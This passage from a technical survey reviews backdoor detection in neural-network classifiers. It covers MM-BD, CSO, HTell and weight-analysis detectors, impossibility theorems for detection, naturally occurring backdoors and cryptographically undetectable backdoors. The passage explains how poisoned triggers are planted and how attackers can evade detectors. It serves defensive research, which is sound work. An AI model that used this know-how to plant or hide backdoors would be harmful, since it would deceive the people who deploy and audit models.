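The p-value is the same kind as PT-RED's, but it is calculated over classes instead of pairs of classes. With ten classes, p falls below 0.05 when G(M_max) is above about 0.9943, which means that only about one clean class in 176 would have a larger margin.

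Step 5 leaves out the largest margin even when the network is clean. PT-RED corrects for this with a truncated distribution, but Wang and colleagues describe no similar correction. With ten classes, they also have only nine values to estimate the curve from.

### Overfitting to a repeated pattern

Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have the largest margin because the network overfits to the trigger. It overfits because the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, while the pictures in a normal class vary a lot. A class of birds, for example, contains several species, seen from different angles and in different light. Overfitting raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of the other classes, and both effects widen the margin.

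They illustrate this with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes, with 500 training points per class. They added either 10 or 100 poisoned points labelled as class 3. The backdoor worked 92% of the time with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. Class 3 had an abnormally large maximum margin in both networks, and it stood out more in the one with 100 poisoned points.

A detector uses the margin instead of the logit alone because a backdoor can also lower the logits of the other classes, which the margin captures. In a CIFAR-10 network with a one-pixel trigger aimed at "deer", the input found by maximizing the deer logit had much lower logits for the other classes than in a clean network.

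Maximising the logit first and computing the margin afterwards does not work well either. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, the input with the highest logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", perhaps because the two objects look alike. The plunger class therefore had a small margin. Many classes resemble another class, so a class that doesn't can look like an outlier. Maximising the margin directly avoids features that similar classes share, and most classes reach a fairly large margin.

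### The 2τ argument

The paper also gives a derivation for a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c·x. Suppose that after training, the correct label of every clean image and the attacker's label of every poisoned image win by at least τ. For a clean image x from the source class s,

w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

The attacker adds the trigger v to this image and labels it as the target class t, so

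w_t·(x+v) − w_s·(x+v) ≥ τ

When the two lines are added, the terms with x cancel:

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the image's margin of τ for its true class and then create a margin of τ for the target class, so the trigger alone favours the target over the true class by at least 2τ. An ordinary training image is only guaranteed to favour its own class by τ.

This result doesn't guarantee that the target class has the largest maximum margin. It compares the target only with source classes, while MM-BD's margin also depends on every other class. If the attacker used one source class, the trigger could favour some third class even more than the target. The values τ and 2τ are also only lower bounds. If τ is 5, a clean class could have a maximum margin of 40 and the target class one of 12 without contradicting the derivation.

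The argument also assumes an additive trigger, since other triggers have no single v to compare. It proves nothing about deep networks, because their logits are not weighted sums of the pixels. For deep networks, the evidence for MM-BD is experimental.

### Results without clean images

The main tests ran MM-BD on the same networks that had produced uneven results for Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and the other detectors. There were 30 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each attack. The table shows the percentage for which MM-BD both detected the backdoor and identified the correct target.

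| Trigger | One source class | Nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| chessboard | 87 | 90 |
| one pixel | 83 | 100 |
| BadNets patch | 90 | 100 |
| one-colour patch | 77 | 100 |
| blend | 87 | 100 |

Of the other detectors in the comparison, only PT-RED and ABS used together came close to this across all five triggers, but they flagged a third of the clean networks. The averages are 98% for nine source classes and 85% for one. This difference fits the gap in the linear argument, since with nine source classes no third class is left out of the comparison.

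MM-BD wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, or 13%, although a threshold of 0.05 should give about 5%. With so few networks, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to an inaccurate null distribution. In a separate test of the threshold, lowering it to 0.005 removed all the false alarms but reduced the average detection rate from 91% to 82%.

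With more classes, MM-BD has more margins from which to estimate the null distribution. It flagged none of 30 clean CIFAR-100 networks and none of ten clean TinyImageNet networks, but it flagged three of 30 clean networks trained on traffic signs, which have 43 classes. It detected chessboard triggers less often than others, catching 73% on the traffic signs and six of ten on CIFAR-100, compared with at least 87% for every other trigger tested there.

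The method is fast because it runs one set of searches per class and doesn't need images to test patterns on. It took 27 seconds per network on CIFAR-10, about half as long as ABS, the next fastest detector. It took 37 seconds on the traffic signs, just under two minutes on CIFAR-100 and about eight minutes on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

MM-BD's search works on any input made of continuous numbers. In tests on recordings of spoken commands, where the trigger replaced 40 of a recording's 8,000 values, MM-BD correctly classified ten clean and ten backdoored networks. It did worse on point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space. The trigger there was a small group of extra points, which could represent something like a ball carried by a pedestrian. MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoors and wrongly flagged two of ten clean networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that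 clean point-cloud networks often have intrinsic backdoors, which are patterns that work like a trigger although nobody planted them. Text has no continuous values to adjust in small steps, so they propose other search methods for it, such as genetic algorithms.

MM-BD also includes a repair method that makes no assumption about the trigger's form. It caps each neuron's activation and lowers the caps as far as it can while keeping the network accurate on clean images. With 20 clean images per class, this reduced the average success rate of the pixel, patch and blend attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 2% and 12%. Chessboard attacks still worked more than 99% of the time. Their trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image, seems to raise many activations slightly instead of a few by a lot, so the caps don't block it.

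### What MM-BD still assumes

The overfitting argument holds only if the network has learned the trigger well. Wang and colleagues tested this with the label-consistent attack, which puts the trigger only on images of the target class. They varied the poisoning rate and trained ten networks at each rate.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
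| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

Missing a trigger that works 11% of the time does little harm in most settings. The second row is more worrying because MM-BD missed four of the ten in that row, and a trigger that works on two images in three is useful to an attacker.

The poisoned images also need something in common. Input-aware triggers look different in every image, but Wang and colleagues argue that they produce similar features in the network. MM-BD detected eight of ten input-aware backdoors, all ten that used a WaNet warp and all three from the label-smoothed attack. It also detected five patch backdoors in networks trained with differential privacy, which should limit overfitting. All the classes had smaller margins in those networks, but the target class's margin still stood out.

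MM-BD also assumes that there are few target classes, because it estimates its null distribution from the classes that are not targets. It excludes only one margin from that estimate, so a second target would distort the null. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target and no ordinary margins remain. Even so, when Wang et al. compared ten networks attacked this way with ten clean ones, a fixed threshold on the margin separated target classes from clean ones almost perfectly. But a defender needs clean networks for the same task to set that threshold, and the usual post-training defender has none.

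A clean network can also learn one class too confidently. In one test, the training set had 1,000 images in each class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD handled a moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it became severe. The usual remedy is to train on each class equally often, but the defender can't check whether the trainer did. In another test, the researchers trained a clean network to have a large margin for one class. It classified 91.4% of images correctly, which is normal for these networks, and had a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. An honest trainer would have no reason to do this, but the example shows that a large margin can arise without a backdoor.

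Wang and colleagues did not test MM-BD on attacks with no trigger. Their argument gives little reason to expect it to detect them, because training a network to misclassify a single chosen image doesn't involve a pattern repeated across many source images. An attacker who controls the training can evade MM-BD, but this takes much more computation and somewhat reduces accuracy and attack success.

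### Fewer poisoned images

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), two of whom had helped design MM-BD, tested it under harder conditions in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They used the lowest poisoning rates that still gave attack success rates of about 90%. They trained ten backdoored networks for each attack and ran each detector five times on every network.

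The table compares the two papers' tests of attacks with one source class on CIFAR-10. The numbers of poisoned images in the later tests are estimates calculated from the poisoning rates. The last column is for CSO (class subspace orthogonalization), which the later paper proposes as an addition to MM-BD.

| Trigger | Poisoned images, original tests | Detected | Poisoned images, later tests | Detected | Detected with CSO |
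|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chessboard | 2,000 | 87% | 100 | 32% | 78% |
| one pixel | 1,000 | 83% | 1,500 | 68% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 500 | 90% | 50 | 66% | 96% |
| blend | 1,000 | 87% | 1,000 | 52% | 84% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates to the smaller number of poisoned images. That is plausible for the chessboard and the patch, but the later blend attack used as many poisoned images as the original, and the one-pixel attack used more. Chance may account for part of the difference, since ten networks are a small sample. The later networks also trained for 100 epochs instead of 60.

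When all nine other classes were sources, MM-BD still detected these four triggers in 82% to 100% of cases on CIFAR-10. It did not detect BppAttack in any of 50 runs, even though the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, so a high attack success rate is not enough for detection. On the traffic signs, however, MM-BD detected the same attack in every run. Detection of input-aware triggers also varied by dataset, with rates of 76% on CIFAR-10, 24% on the traffic signs and zero on a 40-class part of TinyImageNet.

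Yang and colleagues also tried one-source attacks that cause less collateral damage in other classes, and MM-BD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0 and 40%, depending on the trigger. A possible reason is that the linear argument covers only source classes. If the trigger does not work on the other classes, the target class may not outscore them by much.

### Removing what belongs to the class

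CSO deals with the problem that a class with very distinctive objects can have a large margin even in a clean network, and can hide the target class in a backdoored one. The target class's margin can come from both its ordinary features and the trigger, while every other class's margin comes only from its ordinary features. Yang and colleagues therefore make the search avoid the ordinary features and measure the margin that remains.

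In a simple linear model, this completely separates the target class from the clean classes. If the weights of a clean class are a weighted sum of the feature vectors of its training images, an input orthogonal to all of those vectors gets a logit of zero for that class. The target's weights also contain a contribution from the poisoned images. Part of that contribution lies outside the space spanned by the target's clean images, so the search can still find an input with a positive logit for the target.

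For a deep network, CSO needs ten clean images per class. It first uses a mask to pick out the ordinary features at the last convolutional layer, as BTI-DBF does, but it learns a separate mask for each class. The program then looks for an input x that maximises

margin_c(x) − λ·C_c(x)

C_c(x) is the average cosine similarity between the features of x and the masked features of the clean images of class c, with negative values counted as zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The penalty weight λ was 400. For ordinary patches, detection rates changed little for λ between 200 and 800.

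CSO improved most of the detection rates. For the attacks with less collateral damage, it raised them from at most 40% to between 66% and 94%. False alarms also fell, from 14% to 4% of runs on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on the traffic signs. Each false-alarm rate comes from 50 runs on only ten clean networks, so the true rates are uncertain. In most cases, CSO caught more backdoors when maximising the margin than when maximising the logit alone.

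CSO doesn't assume a trigger type, but it does assume that the trigger's features differ from the ordinary features of the target class. The similarity between the two was 0.21 for a blended trigger and 0.32 for a patch, but 0.58 for input-aware triggers and 0.63 for BppAttack. CSO detected only 36% of the BppAttack backdoors on CIFAR-10. Another test was designed to break the assumption, with "dog" as the target class and pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. CSO still detected all of these backdoors when the pieces were faint and 90% when they were 80% opaque.

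### Random features instead of images

HTell, the detector from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, splits the network into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, which turns features into logits. It feeds the head random numbers in place of features, so it doesn't have to search for an input. It then averages the probability that each class receives. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, it reports a backdoor targeting that class.

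HTell assumes that learning the trigger enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. In a linear head, each class has a weight vector and a constant called the bias. The trigger shifts the features in some direction, and this shift must favour the target over every other class. Training can achieve this by lengthening the target's weight vector, changing some of its entries or raising its bias. According to the HTell paper, any of these changes also makes the head assign a larger share of random feature vectors to the target.

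The HTell paper compares HTell with several other detectors that need no images, using 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. DQ looks for a class whose average weight in the final layer is unusually large. FreeEagle and BARBIE search the later part of the network class by class.

| Detector | Backdoored networks caught | Clean networks flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 35% | 19% | 412 s |
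| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% | 538 s |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 6,108 s |
| DQ | 58% | 16% | 0.2 ms |
| HTell | 99% | 2% | 12 ms |

The other detectors had to name the target for a detection to count, but BARBIE did not. On the full benchmark, HTell again caught 99% of the backdoored networks and flagged 2% of the clean ones.

MM-BD's rate of 35% is far below the 91% that its designers reported on CIFAR-10. The mix of attacks can't fully explain the gap, because MM-BD also did poorly in a separate test with ordinary patches on CIFAR-10. It caught only ten of 48 backdoors in ResNet-18 networks, the type used in the original tests. It caught five of 16 when 1% of the training data was poisoned but only one of 16 when 10% was, although repeating the trigger more often should make the margin larger. With the bigger ResNet-50, it flagged 19 of 20 clean networks as backdoored.

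The training method may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* used plain stochastic gradient descent. If margins depend on the training algorithm, MM-BD makes an assumption about training that is unrelated to the trigger. None of the three papers tests whether margins depend on the algorithm. HTell's designers were also promoting a rival method, although they used MM-BD's official code and adjusted its threshold for each dataset and architecture.

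The same benchmark includes backdoors that the attacker plants by editing the parameters directly, without training on poisoned images. MM-BD found about two of these 64 backdoors, and HTell found all of them. MM-BD's low count fits the overfitting argument, since these networks had no repeated trigger to overfit to during training. But MM-BD also missed most of the ordinary backdoors in this benchmark, so the result supports the argument only weakly.

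HTell instead requires example networks already known to be clean or backdoored. Its designers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the type of random numbers, the statistic and the threshold. The best settings depend on the architecture. On EfficientNet, HTell caught 97% of backdoors with normally distributed numbers and 63% with uniform ones, while uniform numbers worked better on ResNet-18. The settings carried over to the directly edited networks, which suggests they may also work on new kinds of attack, but a new architecture requires new example networks.

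A defender with a large collection of models can rank them by HTell's score instead of using the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the average precision of this ranking was between 91% and 100%, where 100% means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. This would help a website that hosts many models, but not a user with only one.

The basic method also relies on one target class standing out. For all-to-all attacks, a variant compares all the classes' responses with their average in known clean networks. It detected 693 of 700 backdoored networks and flagged eight of 210 clean ones. An attacker who controls the training can reduce HTell's detection rate to between 5% and 11% while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. Feeding in the random numbers at an earlier layer brought the rate back to about 90%.

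### Reading the parameters

DQ goes further than HTell by never running the network. This makes it extremely fast, but it depends on the backdoor changing the final layer's weights in one particular way. In the patch tests on CIFAR-10, DQ caught every backdoor in GoogleNet networks, 97% in ResNet-18, 3% in VGG-16 and none in PreActResNet-18. HTell caught at least 97% in each of these architectures, presumably because it measures the effect of the weights rather than looking for one specific change to them.

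Reese and colleagues describe a broader form of weight analysis from the TrojAI programme. The method puts all of a network's parameters into one long list and trains a linear classifier on lists from networks known to be clean or backdoored. It assumes nothing about how the attacker puts the trigger into an image, but it does assume that the clean and backdoored lists differ in a way a linear classifier can detect. The lists must also be aligned so that each position has the same role in every network. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so comparing their raw lists would show differences unrelated to a backdoor.

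Whether the groups differ enough depends on how large the network is for its task. If it has few spare parameters, learning the trigger should change parameters it already uses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites earlier work that trained linear classifiers on parameters after subtracting those of a reference model. That work found that weight analysis may fail entirely to detect poisoning in models with spare capacity, which is consistent with the weaker results on large models in TrojAI.

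## Is detection without assumptions possible in principle?

MM-BD and HTell assume no particular form for the trigger, but both assume that training has changed the network in a particular way. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that a detector that knows nothing about the attack cannot be reliable unless the number of possible inputs is very small. This is true even if the defender has the poisoned training set.

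### Four defenders and a coin toss

Pichler and colleagues describe an attack by two probability distributions. Clean training examples, each an input with its label, come from a distribution P₀, and poisoned examples come from another distribution, P_b. The attacker replaces each clean example with a poisoned one with probability γ, so the examples in a poisoned training set come from the mixture

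P₁ = (1−γ)P₀ + γP_b

A fair coin decides whether the training set is clean or poisoned, and the detector has to guess which. The defender wants the probability of a wrong guess to be at most α for every pair of distributions that might occur. A random guess is wrong with probability 0.5.

Pichler and colleagues compare four defenders, each better informed than the last.

| Defender | What the defender has |
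|---|---|
| holds only the model | the trained model and some clean samples |
| holds the training set | the training set and some clean samples |
| also knows the clean data | the training set and the exact distribution P₀ |
| also knows the poison | the training set, P₀ and P_b |

The first row of the table describes the post-training defender. A better-informed defender can do anything a less informed one can, for example by training the model himself or by drawing clean samples from P₀. Any limit on the defender who knows P₀ therefore also applies to the two defenders above him in the table.

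A defender who knows both distributions has a standard problem in statistics. The best he can do is calculate how probable the training set is under P₀ and under P₁, and choose the more probable explanation. With N training examples, his error is at least

½ − ½γN·TV(P₀, P_b)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. If the attacker poisons 1% of the data and the training set has 50 examples, the error is at least 25% even when TV is 1, because many such training sets contain no poison. With 100 or more examples, the bound no longer limits the error in this case.

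If P_b could be arbitrarily close to P₀, even this defender would fail. Pichler and colleagues therefore consider only pairs with a total variation distance of at least 1−β. With β = 0.001, the two distributions share at most 0.1% of their probability. Detection would then be very easy for a defender who knew P_b. If the attacker had poisoned the whole training set, this defender could guess correctly at least 99.95% of the time from a single example.

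### From 59 flowers to 10^3697 images

The situation changes completely for a defender who knows P₀ exactly but not P_b. The central theorem shows that he needs at least

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X|−1) log(1/2α))

training examples, where |X| is the number of possible examples and log is the natural logarithm. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no training set is large enough. For every detector, there is then some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

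The smallest dataset in the paper is Iris, a table of flower measurements with about 10^6.35, or 2.2 million, possible records. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, β|X| is about 2,239 and log(1/2α) is 1.609, so

N ≥ −0.805 + √(0.648 + 2,238 × 1.609) ≈ 59

Iris contains 150 flowers, too few for the theorem to rule out detection. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so by the same calculation the theorem applies only with more than 10^3697 training images, and the dataset has 50,000. For handwritten digits the minimum is about 10^942 images, or about 10^116 if every pixel is pure black or white.

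The proof works like the birthday problem. Suppose that every possible record is equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random list of records, about 2,239 for Iris, and draws all the poisoned examples from it. A defender who doesn't know the list can notice only that some records occur more often than they should. In a training set of 20 examples, all of them poisoned, the chance that any record occurs twice is about 8%. Without a repeat, the poisoned set looks exactly like 20 clean draws. The theorem shows that the error in this case is at least 42%.

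The defender's problem is that he does not know the poison distribution. If he had the list, he could check the examples against it. More clean samples would not help, because they contain no information about the list. The bound also does not depend on the poisoned fraction γ, so it holds even if the attacker replaces the entire training set.

This construction is far from a real attack. If every array of pixels is equally likely, almost all the clean images are noise. The definition also requires only that the poison come from a different distribution, not that training on it produce a working backdoor. The figure of 10^3697 is the requirement for a guarantee against every conceivable attack, not a measure of how hard it is to find a sticker in a set of photographs.

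Pichler and colleagues also give a small example in which the attack does change the classifier. They drew 150 points on a plane in two classes and poisoned about half of them. The detector reduced each point and its label to a single number by projecting onto a fixed direction, then tested whether the numbers were distributed as in clean data. The attacker, who knew this direction, reversed the labels of the poisoned points and shifted the points to keep the distribution of the numbers the same. The test gave a p-value of 0.24 and so missed the attack, although the boundary between the classes had moved. A projection onto another direction might have revealed the attack, but an attacker who knew about that projection would have chosen a different shift. In the theorem, too, the attacker can choose the poison after the defender has chosen the detector.

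### Why training-stage defences can still succeed

The theorem guarantees only that every detector fails against some attack, which is consistent with Spectral Signatures removing all 500 poisoned images in one of its tests. The attackers in that test had not designed their poison to defeat Spectral Signatures, and the later hidden-trigger attack mostly evaded it.

The bound also vanishes when β is zero, that is, when clean data could never contain a poisoned example. A defender who knows P₀ then only has to find one example that is impossible in clean data. If each of 1,000 training examples has a 1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that none of them is poisoned is about 0.004%. A stop sign with a yellow square and a speed-limit label is close to this case because it would almost never appear in clean data. For images, however, β has to be almost exactly zero, because the bound depends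 on β multiplied by the enormous number of possible images.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough. A defender who knows P₀ can keep the error to α if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1−β)²/|X|²)

The detector counts how often each possible record occurs and reports a backdoor if the frequencies are too far from P₀. The number of examples, N, has to grow somewhat faster than the square of |X|. For Iris with 10% of the data poisoned, the formula gives about 4×10^15 examples, so the two theorems don't settle whether detection is possible with between 59 and 4×10^15 examples.

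Another theorem gives a condition under which a defender with the training set and enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows P_b. The condition is that the possible attacks are limited enough for a detector to learn out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data that does not come from the clean distribution, from clean samples, with an error that approaches the best possible one at a guaranteed rate. Restricting the possible attacks is itself an assumption. The theorem also does not cover a defender who holds only the model, since training may erase some of the evidence.

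Pichler and colleagues call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility", but they accept that detectors can work against specific kinds of attack. Their result rules out the claim that a detector could handle any attack because it makes no assumption about the trigger. The result does not refute MM-BD, which assumes a high attack success rate and few target classes.

### A cat in a hat

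A trigger may also be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and leaving the labels correct. A network trained on these images tended to classify other pictures as cats when they contained a hat. An honest dataset could also contain cats in hats, and a network trained on it might learn the same association.

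An attacker does not have to change the training data to have a working trigger. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball to an image can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". The ABS paper had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other images makes a network more likely to predict "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. They support this with examples and do not prove it as a theorem. They find four kinds of assumption in existing defences:

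- Poisoned images form a separate group in the network's features.
- The trigger has a certain size, shape or other structure.
- Training on poisoned images does not improve accuracy on clean ones.
- The clean data contains enough widespread features that the network can do without any small group of examples.

An attacker can violate each of the first three assumptions. For example, poisoned images with correct labels can help the network classify clean ones. The last assumption allows a guarantee against any attack below a certain size. But many useful features appear in only a few images, so the guarantee can cover only very few poisoned examples if the network is to stay accurate.

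Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average margin of the correct label (for poisoned images, the attacker's label) on images with a certain feature, after training on k other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed can improve the network's results on that breed considerably, while adding one with sky in it changes little. For a backdoor to work, g must be low without poisoned images and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the trigger first in that case.

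To apply this idea, they trained 100,000 networks for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the training set. From the results they estimated how much each training image affects the network's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another, removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained.

The experiments covered eight attacks. The networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly before the defence, and between 83% and 85% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence that assumes poisoned images do not help with clean ones, also restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 82% for seven of the attacks and to 71% for the other. Success against these attacks therefore did not depend on the new assumption.

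One attack shows how the strongest-feature assumption can fail. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, and the network learned the trigger fully from half of those images. Additional poisoned images made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero and separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.61. Using subsets of 30% instead of half raised the AUC to 0.99. The argument guarantees that g rises steeply somewhere, but not that it does so where the defender measures it. Khaddaj and colleagues could find the right point because they knew which images were poisoned.

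### Backdoors that nobody planted

The tennis ball is one of many patterns that act as backdoor triggers in normally trained networks. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 such networks from trusted sources and found 315 of these patterns, at least one in every network. They call them "inherent backdoors", while the group's earlier preprint calls them "natural backdoors". Wang and colleagues call similar patterns in point-cloud classifiers "intrinsic backdoors".

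By the definition of Tao and colleagues, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Some transformation of the input makes it predict a chosen target class.
- The same transformation works on most inputs of the class under attack.
- People would still classify the transformed inputs correctly.

It does not matter whether anyone planted the vulnerability. A program cannot check the last condition directly, so Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on how much the transformation may change the input. They measure this change differently for each kind of trigger, for example by counting changed pixels for a patch or comparing style statistics for a colour filter. The practical definition therefore depends on a measure of size, as trigger inversion does.

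Some of these vulnerabilities are severe. An ImageNet classifier from the official PyTorch website assigned 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class when a patch covered 0.9% of each image. A pattern whose shape and position depended on the image made another classifier from the same site label every cat in the test as a bird. A text classifier misclassified 90% of its test reviews when they contained the word "tomatoes".

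The preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, reports that existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 patterns. (It counts 56 models instead of 54.) Those findings are false alarms for a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, but correct for one who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit it. In the second case, the scanners also missed at least 250 patterns.

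A limit on the trigger's size cannot always catch planted triggers without also flagging honest networks. The 0.9% patch is about a fifth the size of the planted patch that the same study uses for comparison, which covers 4.6% of the image. A limit loose enough to catch the planted patch would also flag the honest network. The two patches come from different networks, though, so a detector that compares the classes within one network might still tell them apart.

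Tao and colleagues attribute inherent backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the architecture and training method. Retraining a model to resist the patterns can remove some of these backdoors. According to the preprint, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Pichler's defender fails because he does not know the attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a defender can fail even if he knows exactly how the attacker works, except for a secret key. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then sell applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

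In cryptography, "undetectable" means that no algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one in a feasible amount of time, except with negligible probability. The strength of an undetectability result depends on what the defender may inspect.

The first construction works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The attacker adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns the attacker's answer. Ordinary inputs almost never pass the check.

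If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient search can find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Trigger inversion therefore cannot recover the trigger, no matter how flexible a formula it uses. But a defender who can read the classifier's code or parameters might recognise the signature check, because this construction does not hide it.

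The second construction hides the backdoor from a defender who can inspect everything, including the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and whose training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret direction, and otherwise trains the network honestly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with a different activation function, based on another problem thought to be hard.

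The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same small vector to any input. This is an additive perturbation, the type of trigger PT-RED looks for, so even a correct assumption about the trigger's form is not always enough to detect a backdoor. The proof does not cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer. It is also unknown whether the hidden backdoor would survive further training.

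Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find perturbations that fool the network at least as well as the attacker's. The same must be true of the honest network, or the difference would reveal the backdoor. The backdoor is therefore hard to detect but gives the attacker little extra power.

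Their own construction gives the trainer a real advantage and covers deep networks, under three conditions:

- The first layer has fixed random weights and compresses n input values to a smaller number, m.
- The later layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The trainer generates the first layer's weights in a special way and obtains a secret vector z. Adding z to any input may change the input a lot but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without z can find two different inputs whose outputs are that close. The trainer could use z to make the network treat an input as nearly identical to a very different one, but unlike most backdoors, this one does not let the trainer choose a label.

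Unlimited computing power would not help a defender detect this tampering, because the backdoored and honest networks come from almost the same distribution. The best possible test improves on guessing by at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Honest networks of this kind also contain inputs with nearly equal outputs. The main difference is that only the trainer of a backdoored network knows where they are, and inspecting the network cannot reveal that knowledge.

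A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. Alternatively, the trainer could prove that they followed the agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers, but this only helps a client who can specify the whole procedure in advance.

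### Judging a single input

Because undetectable backdoors exist, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an input and ask only whether it activates a backdoor. They define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions. Each function labels every input 0 or 1.
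2. Chance draws the trigger x* from the same distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must give x* a different label from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose the functions after seeing the trigger, he could swap their roles, so that the apparently original function was the one with the special case. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

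With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "in proportion to". The number d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels.

The defender draws a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to learn what label the given input should have. He repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, he flags the input. Each sample contains only about 1/(5ε) inputs, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, so it usually includes none whose labels the attacker changed. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this method errs at most about 0.15% of the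 time.

The method of Christiano and colleagues makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like, but it restricts the attacker in other ways. The function must belong to a class of limited flexibility, the backdoor must affect few inputs, and the attack must work for a random trigger. These restrictions make the result compatible with that of Pichler and colleagues, whose impossibility result also covers judging single inputs. Large neural networks can fit huge numbers of arbitrary labels, so the guarantee would apply to them only if the backdoor affected an extremely small share of inputs.

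The general method can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever there is an efficient way to learn the class of functions from examples. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. This obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker changes the function only at the trigger and scrambles the result. Even when given the trigger, an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess. This result does not settle the question for ordinary backdoors, because an attacker who only poisons training data has no obvious way to plant such a scrambled circuit.

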